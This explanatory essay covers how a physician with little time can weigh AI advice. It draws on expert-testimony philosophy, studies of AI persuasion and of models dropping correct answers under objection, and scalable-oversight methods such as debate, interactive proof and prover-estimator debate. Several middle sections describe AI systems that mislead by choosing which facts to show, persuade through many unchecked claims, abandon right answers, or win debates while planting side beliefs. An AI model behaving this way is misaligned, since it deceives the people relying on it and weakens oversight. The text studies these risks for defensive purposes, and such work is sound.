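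Huemer illustrates the point with a student who has taken a course in critical thinking, studied whether moral statements express beliefs, and concluded that they don't. Few people would adopt this view just because he had reached it. But if his method isn't reliable enough for others to trust the result, it is hard to see why he should trust it himself.

Huemer argues that weighing one's own opinion together with the experts' would probably do more harm than good, because one more amateur opinion adds very little and people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. This is convincing when there are many independent experts, but less so when there is only one adviser, because a second opinion can then change one's confidence considerably, as in the example where a 90% reliable adviser and a 70% reliable person agreed.

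Several philosophers have defended critical thinking against Huemer. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values it only for its reliability, and links its value to forming and using a critical identity. That may be a good reason to teach it, but it doesn't make the physician's reading of thirty steps any more reliable. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Huemer argues, however, that bias among experts favours thinking for oneself only if ordinary people are less biased.

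A better reply is that reasonable trust requires critical thinking. Before a person adopts the experts' view, she has to work out who the experts are and whether they agree. Huemer assumes she has already done this work when he defines the experts as people who are informed and intelligent.

He also allows that people may need to think for themselves on questions that nobody has discussed publicly. AI systems often give advice on such questions. The physician can't look up what most cardiologists think about this patient. She has one system's advice, and perhaps a colleague's, and must decide how much to trust each.

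### How a novice can judge experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she can't judge the subject herself. He calls a statement esoteric if she can't establish its truth and exoteric if she can. The blood thinner's name is exoteric for almost anyone who can read the chart, while the claim that lupus often inflames the heart's lining in such patients is esoteric for most people.

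An expert's argument can justify a novice's belief directly if the novice can check its steps. If too many steps depend on specialist knowledge the novice lacks, the argument may still justify the belief indirectly. If one expert rebuts all of her opponent's points and the opponent rebuts none of hers, the novice can infer that the first expert probably knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers may also suggest mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give such answers without mastering the subject.

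Language models make that warning more important. They can answer almost any objection fluently in a few seconds, whether or not they are right, so their fluency is almost no evidence that they are right.

Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence: agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts by third parties (including formal qualifications), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He analyses agreement with likelihood ratios. Suppose one expert believes a claim and another agrees. The second opinion adds evidence only if

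P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

For example, a guru's followers agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. A second expert's agreement can also add no evidence even if the expert doesn't copy every opinion, as in the earlier case of a person who agreed with her adviser three times in four whether the adviser was right or wrong. But if another AI system would agree with the hospital's system 80% of the time when the diagnosis is right and only 40% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement doubles the odds that the diagnosis is right.

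Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs to show how financial interests might affect experts' conclusions. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen better drugs to study, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but it is still a reason to give less weight to a favourable result that a company has paid for.

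Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can use them even if she can't work out the right answers herself, because some answers become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone who is there on the day can see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, the novice can infer that this person has special knowledge.

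These tests require some skill. A novice may mistake a worthless qualification for a good one, or fail to notice that two experts learned from the same teacher. The tests also take time, so a hospital should do most of the testing before it installs the system rather than leave it to the physician at night.

### Evidence that an advocate has selected

An adviser can mislead you by choosing which true facts to show you. Suppose a patient's record contains ten findings that bear on lupus. Each points towards lupus in 80% of patients who have it and in 30% of patients who don't, independently of the others. (These numbers are also invented.) The system reports three of the findings, all pointing towards lupus.

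| How the three findings came to be reported | Likelihood ratio for lupus |
|---|---|
| The system chose three of the ten at random | 19 |
| The system shows three favourable findings whenever the record has at least three | 1.6 |
| The system shows every favourable finding, and there were only three | 1/340 |

If the system chooses findings at random, each favourable finding multiplies the odds of lupus by 80 ÷ 30, so three multiply them by about 19. If it selects favourable findings, the physician learns only that the record had at least three of them. This is true of almost every patient with lupus, but also of 62% of the others. In the last row, she can infer that the other seven findings point away from lupus, and the ten together are very strong evidence against it.

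A longer record makes it easier to select findings that support a given diagnosis. With twenty findings instead of ten, 96% of patients without lupus would have at least three that point towards it, and the ratio in the middle row would fall to 1.04. An AI system that can read a patient's whole history in seconds will almost always be able to find something to support its recommendation.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a sceptical listener can sometimes overcome this problem. Suppose the physician knows that the system wants her to believe in lupus, that it has ten findings, and that it can't invent any. She can then assume that any finding it leaves out is unfavourable. A system with four favourable findings would show all four, because showing three would make her think it had only three. The same reasoning applies to any number of favourable findings,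 so her scepticism leads the system to show all of them.

This works only if she knows what the adviser wants and what it could have shown her, and she often knows neither when the adviser is an AI system. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between advisers with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce the need for such knowledge, because each has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out.

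In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied advocates who choose which investigation to carry out and must report the result honestly. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, of whom exactly half are guilty, and the judge convicts them all.

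The judge knows how the investigation works and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but only 70% of his verdicts are right, the same as if he had acquitted everyone. A physician who lets an AI system decide which test to order could be in the same position if the system gave more weight to getting its recommendation accepted than to the patient's welfare.

She can partly protect herself by asking the system to list every finding against its diagnosis. The system could then hide a finding only by answering a direct question incompletely, and she might catch the omission by spot-checking the record.

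### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and people are in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved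 opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems led them by 4.6 points in an analysis that pooled the three experiments, and by 6.0 points in an analysis of only the experiment in which the debaters took part. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average.

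Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have said in their place. The coaching increased their persuasive effect by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI systems still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to roughly human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

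Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from the quantity of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between a few group averages, so they don't prove that adding a claim to an argument makes it more persuasive.

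Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

We can't estimate the likelihood ratio of being convinced by an AI system from these experiments, because nobody knows which of the policy proposals are right. But accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, which suggests that a listener who can't check individual claims learns little from finding them convincing. Knowing the subject helped a little, since the AI systems' lead over humans in persuasion was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

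The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Much of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation, though the researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. This decay is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, because people can reconsider before they vote, but it wouldn't help a physician who acts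 on an argument within ten minutes.

The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, who discussed policy in text with strangers and had little to lose if they were wrong. A physician has training, a patient in front of her and a strong reason to be careful. She may be harder to mislead, but like them, she would have too little time to check every claim in an argument with thirty steps. She could ask the system for the three most important steps and check those. This would reduce the effect of the number of claims, though the system would still choose which three she checks.

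### What AI systems do when users object

Another way to test an argument is to object to it. If an adviser usually defended its right answers and gave up its wrong ones, its response would help to show whether an answer was right. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how 14 language models respond to objections. The researchers asked each model 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged the answers with template remarks that contained no new evidence, such as "That's completely false."

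The models kept their original claim in 65% of 32,340 responses, modified it in 18%, abandoned it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.2 abandoning its claim in 0.8% of responses and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. More capable models were not consistently more likely to keep their claims. Another AI system classified the responses, and it was less reliable at telling whether a claim had been modified or left unchanged than whether it had been kept or dropped.

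An apology was a poor sign that a model had changed its claim. The models apologised in a third of responses, but kept the original claim in 59% of those. A user who reads only the first line of such a response might think the model has withdrawn the claim.

About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that changed its answer because someone contradicted it was usually abandoning a correct one. Alnasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which models reversed their answers 46% of the time when users asked "are you sure?", and average accuracy fell by 17%. The models in both studies are older than the best ones now available.

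The models gave too few wrong first answers for the figures to show whether they give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. A physician would need to know this to learn anything from a system's refusal to back down. If a system keeps 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, it is only 1.01 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, so its refusal is almost no evidence that it is right. For a system that keeps 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the ratio is 3, and a refusal would be some evidence that the answer is right.

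When challenged on health advice, the models referred the user to someone else, often a doctor, in 57% of responses. This may be sensible for a patient at home, but it doesn't help a user who is a doctor.

The physician will learn more by objecting with a specific fact than by merely saying that the system is wrong. She can also open a new conversation, give the system the same record and ask it to make the best case that the blood thinner has failed. She assumes that at most one of the two diagnoses is right, so at least one of the two arguments must have a false conclusion. If both convince her, she knows that the system can persuade her of a false diagnosis of this patient, and she should put much less weight on having found no flaw in its argument for steroids.

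## How far a weaker judge can check a stronger reasoner

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. To factor 8,633 by hand, you might have to try 24 primes to find that it is 89 × 97. Someone given those two numbers can confirm the answer with one multiplication. This is why a person can sometimes check an adviser who is far better at the subject.

Some claims take about as much work to check as to establish. To confirm by the same method that 8,641 is prime, a checker has to do all 24 divisions herself, because any of the 24 primes might divide it. The physician's thirty steps probably include claims of both kinds. If one step is that the patient had a positive antibody test in March, she can read the report. If another is that nothing else explains why he is getting worse, she has to consider every other explanation, which is most of the work of diagnosing him.

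### Formal proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of which an unreleased AI model had produced by one fixed procedure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of computing each. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that many of the papers run to over 100 pages and that mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the breakthroughs are. Checking these results may take readers far more work than finding them took the model.

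Formal proof makes most of that reading unnecessary. Lean is a programming language in which an author can write a proof that a computer can check. The checker accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. A reader then has to trust only that the checker works and that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims.

The formal statement can be wrong even when the proof is valid. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, an open problem, but carelessly defines "prime" so that every odd number counts. Lean would accept the proof, which is easy because every even number is the sum of two odd numbers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes the same risk when a program turns an informal proof into a formal one.

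Even so, a person has much less to read. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI release of 249 pages, with ten results and a Lean proof for each. Someone who trusts Lean can skip the arguments and study the formal statements and definitions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model also wrote the formal proofs. That is a good reason for a mathematician to read the statements, though it doesn't make the proofs less reliable.

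Many of the October results have no machine-checkable proof. Hindustan Times reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems have one, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. The figures may differ because OpenAI is adding formal proofs as they become available, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. OpenAI warns that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

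Experts may be unable to check the remaining papers by reading them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. When the writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence of an error, because a weaker model might well react the same way to a correct proof of something so surprising.

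Formal proof would help the physician only a little, because Lean could confirm that a diagnosis follows from premises about the patient but not that the laboratory report belongs to the patient.

### Long informal arguments

If each of the physician's 25 unchecked steps was 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, there was a 78% chance that all of them were right. With 100 such steps, the chance falls to about 37%, so the argument probably contains an error even though each step looks almost certain.

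Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. If exactly one step in a 100-step argument is wrong and a reader checks 20 at random, she has only a one in five chance of finding it, even if she never misjudges a step. If all 20 pass, the likelihood ratio in favour of a sound argument is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. For a 95% chance of finding the flaw, she would have to check 95 steps.

Sampling works much better when a false conclusion would require many errors. If at least ten of the 100 steps must be wrong for the conclusion to be false, 20 random checks will find at least one error about 90% of the time, and 20 passes give a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favor of the conclusion. An argument might have this property if it reaches its conclusion by many separate routes.

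*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) studies an exact version of this condition. It calls a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it relies on change. If an output can be false only when more than 5% of those answers are wrong, then 59 random checks on a false output will find a wrong answer at least 95% of the time, whether the computation relies on a thousand answers or a million. In one experiment, a program checked robust computations that used up to 67 million judgements by an image classifier, and it needed a median of about 76 judgements.

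Guan and colleagues also cite proofs that no efficient method can check every computation that relies on outside answers, such as human judgements. Some restriction like robustness is therefore necessary. An argument isn't robust if one wrong step ruins its conclusion.

### Interactive proof

A checker can do better if each check tests the whole answer at once. Suppose an AI system claims to have multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, to get a third, C. If each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. A checker who already has C can instead choose a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and test whether

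A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is right, the two sides always match. If even one entry of C is wrong, they differ at least half the time. To see why, suppose the wrong entry is in column 7. Switching the seventh number in r between 0 and 1 changes the two sides by different amounts in that entry's row, so they can't match for both values. Each check takes at most three million multiplications.

If ten independent checks each miss a wrong answer half the time, all ten miss it with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. The system can't improve these odds by being clever or persuasive, because it has to give its answer before the checker chooses the random numbers.

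Computer scientists have extended this idea to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. A good interactive proof is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one except with small probability.

In the classical theory the verifier is a program that never makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person and work out what she needs in order to have similar guarantees:

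- She needs to know a limit on how often a false claim would pass her check, whatever the AI system answers.
- She needs to know how reliably she carries out the check, even when the system's answers are confusing.
- A true claim must pass whenever the system answers adequately and she makes no mistake.
- The claim must stay fixed, and she must decide in advance how many passes she requires and have time for that many.

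Suppose a correctly executed check passes a false claim half the time, and she executes 95% of her checks correctly. In the worst case, every mistake leads her to pass a false claim or reject a true one, so a false claim passes each check with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5%. The table assumes that the system always answers adequately and that she rejects the claim at the first failed check.

| Passes she requires | Chance she accepts a false claim (at most) | Chance she accepts a true claim (at least) |
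|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 95% |
| 5 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |

Extra checks protect the judge against accepting false claims, but each check gives her another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. This risk grows as the review goes on, because she tires and makes more mistakes.

Splitting a review into small checks can be better than doing one large check. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a person who multiplies two matrices directly is right 94% of the time, so she might accept a false answer about 6% of the time. With the same total effort, five random checks reduce this to 3% and still accept at least 91% of true answers. These figures depend on how hard each task is assumed to be, and if the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication is halved, that method is good enough too. Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the checker in their simulations, so they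 did not measure how reliable people are.

Their other example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. If the organiser notices that a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, she can reject the claim at once. Justifying acceptance is harder. If there are 100 requirements and one conflict, a randomly drawn requirement reveals the conflict only 1% of the time. She would need 299 independent draws to be 95% sure of finding it, so it would be quicker to check all 100.

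The physician's checks usually fail the condition about false claims. She may find the antibody result in the laboratory report, but she would find the same result whether lupus had inflamed the heart or the blood thinner had failed in a patient who also has lupus. Asking the system to explain a step may help her decide what to check, but under the rules of Zhang and colleagues the explanation doesn't count as evidence.

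Unlike a human expert, an AI system can be returned to a saved state after each question. Guan and colleagues propose doing this so that the system can't adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones. A user can do something similar by asking related questions in separate conversations, if the system keeps no memory between them.

### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that making a false argument convincing would be harder than exposing it. If an argument has 100 steps and the opponent points out the wrong one, the judge has to check only that step.

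*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which depends on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

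Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a simpler form of debate:

1. The judge reads two rival statements, picks one and gives her confidence.
2. Two copies of an AI system each receive one of the statements to defend.
3. Both write an argument of up to 100 words, read each other's, and reply, for three rounds in all.
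4. The judge reads the transcript and picks again.

They compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI system defends one statement, and half the time that is the false one. The judge questions the system over three rounds and then picks a statement. This resembles asking a chatbot for advice, except that a chatbot isn't normally wrong half the time.

The statements concerned ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about their subject, and each judge saw only one case. After debate, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

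A final accuracy of 57.6% is low, since judges choosing between two statements would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about ten points either way. The debate group also started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group and finished about nine points ahead, but chance could easily produce a final gap of that size between groups this small. The experiment is decent evidence that reading a debate corrects some false beliefs, but weak evidence that it makes people reliable judges.

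If the two statements are equally likely at the start, such a judge's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 57.6 ÷ 42.4, or about 1.4. When people who had read a debate rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, a ratio of 3, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Combining several people's votes raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

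AI judges gained less from debate than human judges did. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, though the drop could be chance, while GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Neither Gemini model tested under the same conditions changed significantly, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer many of the questions, so they had less room to improve than the human judges. In groups made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, but the reverse was true in groups of different models. This suggests that the physician would learn more from a second opinion by a different model than from several copies of the hospital's system.

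*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between the two procedures with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. The judges could question the debaters, who could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The consultancy results depended heavily on which side the consultant had to defend.

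| Judge's first answer | Answer the consultant defended | Judges who were right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, half of the judges abandoned that answer. Across all sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. A judge's agreement was therefore weak evidence that the consultant was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

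These results don't show that people should prefer a debate to a good adviser. If the consultant had defended the right answer 90% of the time and the judges had still responded as they did, they would have been right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after debate. If they had always believed the consultant, they would have been right 90% of the time. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how often the adviser defends the right answer, or when the adviser might want to mislead.

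Earlier experiments, which Carro and colleagues review, had mixed results. Short debates about reading passages didn't improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that such debates also helped weaker AI judges. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debates without a hidden text had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The physician's situation is closer to the experiments with a hidden text, because the system has read the whole record and she hasn't had time to.

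Debate also depends on at least one debater competently defending the truth, and neither will if both make the same mistake. The winner may also influence what the judge believes about other matters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can often choose among winning arguments based on what else they convey. A system could win a debate about the patient's heart with accurate arguments that also leave the physician with a poor opinion of a rival drug, and checking the verdict wouldn't reveal this.

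### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can locate with reasonable effort. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments. The basic form of debate fails against such arguments because the opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to name the false step.

Computers can quickly show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far longer than any debate. Suppose a judge doesn't understand the quick test. A dishonest debater tells him that the number is prime because it has no factor in range 1, none in range 2, and so on through 100 ranges that cover every possible value of the smaller prime factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. The opponent has to attack one, and since she can't find the factor, she will probably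 choose a true one and lose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with such arguments. In this example, it would work roughly like this:

1. The prover claims that the number is prime and lists the 100 smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability. She gives each one 99%, which fits her view that exactly one is false.
3. The prover has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low.
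4. The two debate that smaller claim in the same way, splitting it further until they reach a question the judge can answer himself.

The prover loses if he can't show that one of the estimator's probabilities is substantially wrong. The estimator's 99% is only one percentage point too low for each of the 99 true claims. It is much too high for the false claim, but the prover doesn't know which claim that is, and pointing it out would refute his own argument. The estimator therefore wins without finding the factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average while using about as much computation as the prover.

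This protection also makes the procedure reject some correct arguments. Suppose the number really is prime, and an honest prover lists the same 100 ranges. The estimator can again give each claim 99%. The right figure is now 100% for all of them, but each estimate is only one point too low, so the procedure can't distinguish this argument from the earlier one and rejects it too.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if he finds what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. To argue that a computer program works, he might offer many overlapping tests that together make this probable, even if no single test is conclusive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to require stability when people's judgements are imprecise. But some true claims may have no stable argument that anyone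 can find in time, and the procedure would reject them.

The guarantees also assume that the problem can be divided into questions people answer correctly, and that training produces debaters who play their roles nearly as well as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that a faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, and that three researchers later found and fixed the error. This shows that experts can miss a flaw in an informal proof even with plenty of time.

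### What a judge can check in ten minutes

A judge with little time can check an argument if a false conclusion would probably fail a quick test. Machine-checked proofs with short statements meet this condition, as do calculations she can spot-check at random. If someone claims that a schedule or a drug combination is unsafe and names the conflict, she can look it up. If an argument has many separate lines of support, she can check a sample of them, as long as the conclusion would still hold without a few.

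A weaker judge can check little of a long chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary and most steps need specialist knowledge. She also can't quickly check that the system has considered every alternative. Asking for more explanation may make checking harder, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can produce claims much faster than people can check them.

The physician could ask a different AI system for the strongest objection to the steroids and for one fact, in the record or at the bedside, that would settle whether the objection is right. If the objection is that the antibody result belongs to another patient with the same name, she can check in a minute, but if it concerns how often lupus inflames the heart in patients taking blood thinners, she probably can't resolve it tonight.

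A full debate would take too long, since the sessions in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes each. Even a verdict that is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, which would raise her probability of an inflamed heart from 20% to 37%. Fluid on the bedside ultrasound, in the earlier example, would raise it from 20% to 60%. If she has time for only one, she should do the ultrasound.

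## Why no decision procedure can think of everything

The physician has ten minutes, and deciding how to use them takes up part of that time. Anyone making a decision faces the same difficulty, because thinking takes time, and so does deciding how long to think. The classical theory of rational choice does not account for this time. In that theory, a rational person considers every available action, every possible outcome of each action, and how probable and how good each outcome is. She then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

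The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people make, or could make, these calculations in complicated situations. In chess, one of his examples, eight moves by each player can go in about 10^24 ways, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would need about 30 million years. When Simon looked only for a line of play that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions from the middle of a game.

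### Settling for good enough

Simon's alternative to finding the best option is to set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which he soon began to call satisficing. A man selling his house might decide that $15,000 (in 1955 prices) is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. He raises his standard if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come.

Simon argues that the seller may not be able to compare an offer of $16,000 with one of $25,000, because he often has to accept or refuse one offer before he sees the next. This is Simon's reply to the objection that $25,000 is better, even if both offers are acceptable.

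Sometimes the seller can calculate the best standard. Suppose he has three days and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day he has to take the offer he gets, which is worth $15,000 on average. So on the second day he should refuse $12,000. Reaching the second day is therefore worth (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) ÷ 3 = $16,000, so on the first day he should accept only $18,000. Simon derives the general rule that each day's standard should equal what the seller can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day.

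To use this rule, the seller has to know how likely each offer is on every future day, and he seldom does. Simon thinks a real seller will start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust his price until someone accepts it, without calculating any probabilities.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), object that satisficing describes how people behave but provides no general method for deciding how they should. They have a point, because a seller who accepts any offer of $12,000 or more is also satisficing, but averages $15,000 in the three-day example instead of about $16,700.

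### When free information helps

Someone who satisfices ignores information that they could have collected. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change what you do. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

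Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. You can stake $1, and you gain $1 if the horse wins. You give it a 40% chance, so a bet would lose 20 cents on average, and you don't bet. Then a tipster offers to tell you for free whether he expects Red Rum to win. You think he is equally likely to say yes or no. If he says yes, your probability will rise to 60%, and a bet will gain 20 cents on average. If he says no, it will fall to 20%, and you won't bet. Listening to him is therefore worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 cents on average.

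Now suppose the tip would move your probability only to 45% or 35%. You wouldn't bet in either case, so the tip is worth nothing, but it does no harm.

The proof generalises this. For each thing you might learn, you will choose the action that is best given what you have learned. That action is at least as good, in that case, as the one you would have taken without looking. If this holds for every possible result, it also holds on average:

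average over results of (expected utility of the best action given that result) ≥ expected utility of the best action chosen without looking

The theorem is about averages, so a free tip can still mislead you into losing a dollar.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false because the proof depends on assumptions that sometimes fail. One is that looking takes no time or money and makes you miss no opportunities. Another is that your options stay open after you look. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it before it is needed, which shows that it was dry but uses it up.

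You also have to expect to use the information well. Suppose you know that you get carried away and bet whenever a tipster says yes. With the weaker tip, you would bet half the time at a 45% chance of winning. Listening would cost you 5 cents on average, so you would do better not to ask. Scott Alexander has the same justification for refusing to weigh clever arguments about ancient history.

Information can also harm you if other people react to your having it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a game by Martin Osborne in which two players each receive 2 units if neither knows a certain fact. If one player learns it and the other knows this, the informed player receives at most 1.5. She receives less because her opponent can predict that she will use the information, so he changes his move to protect himself.

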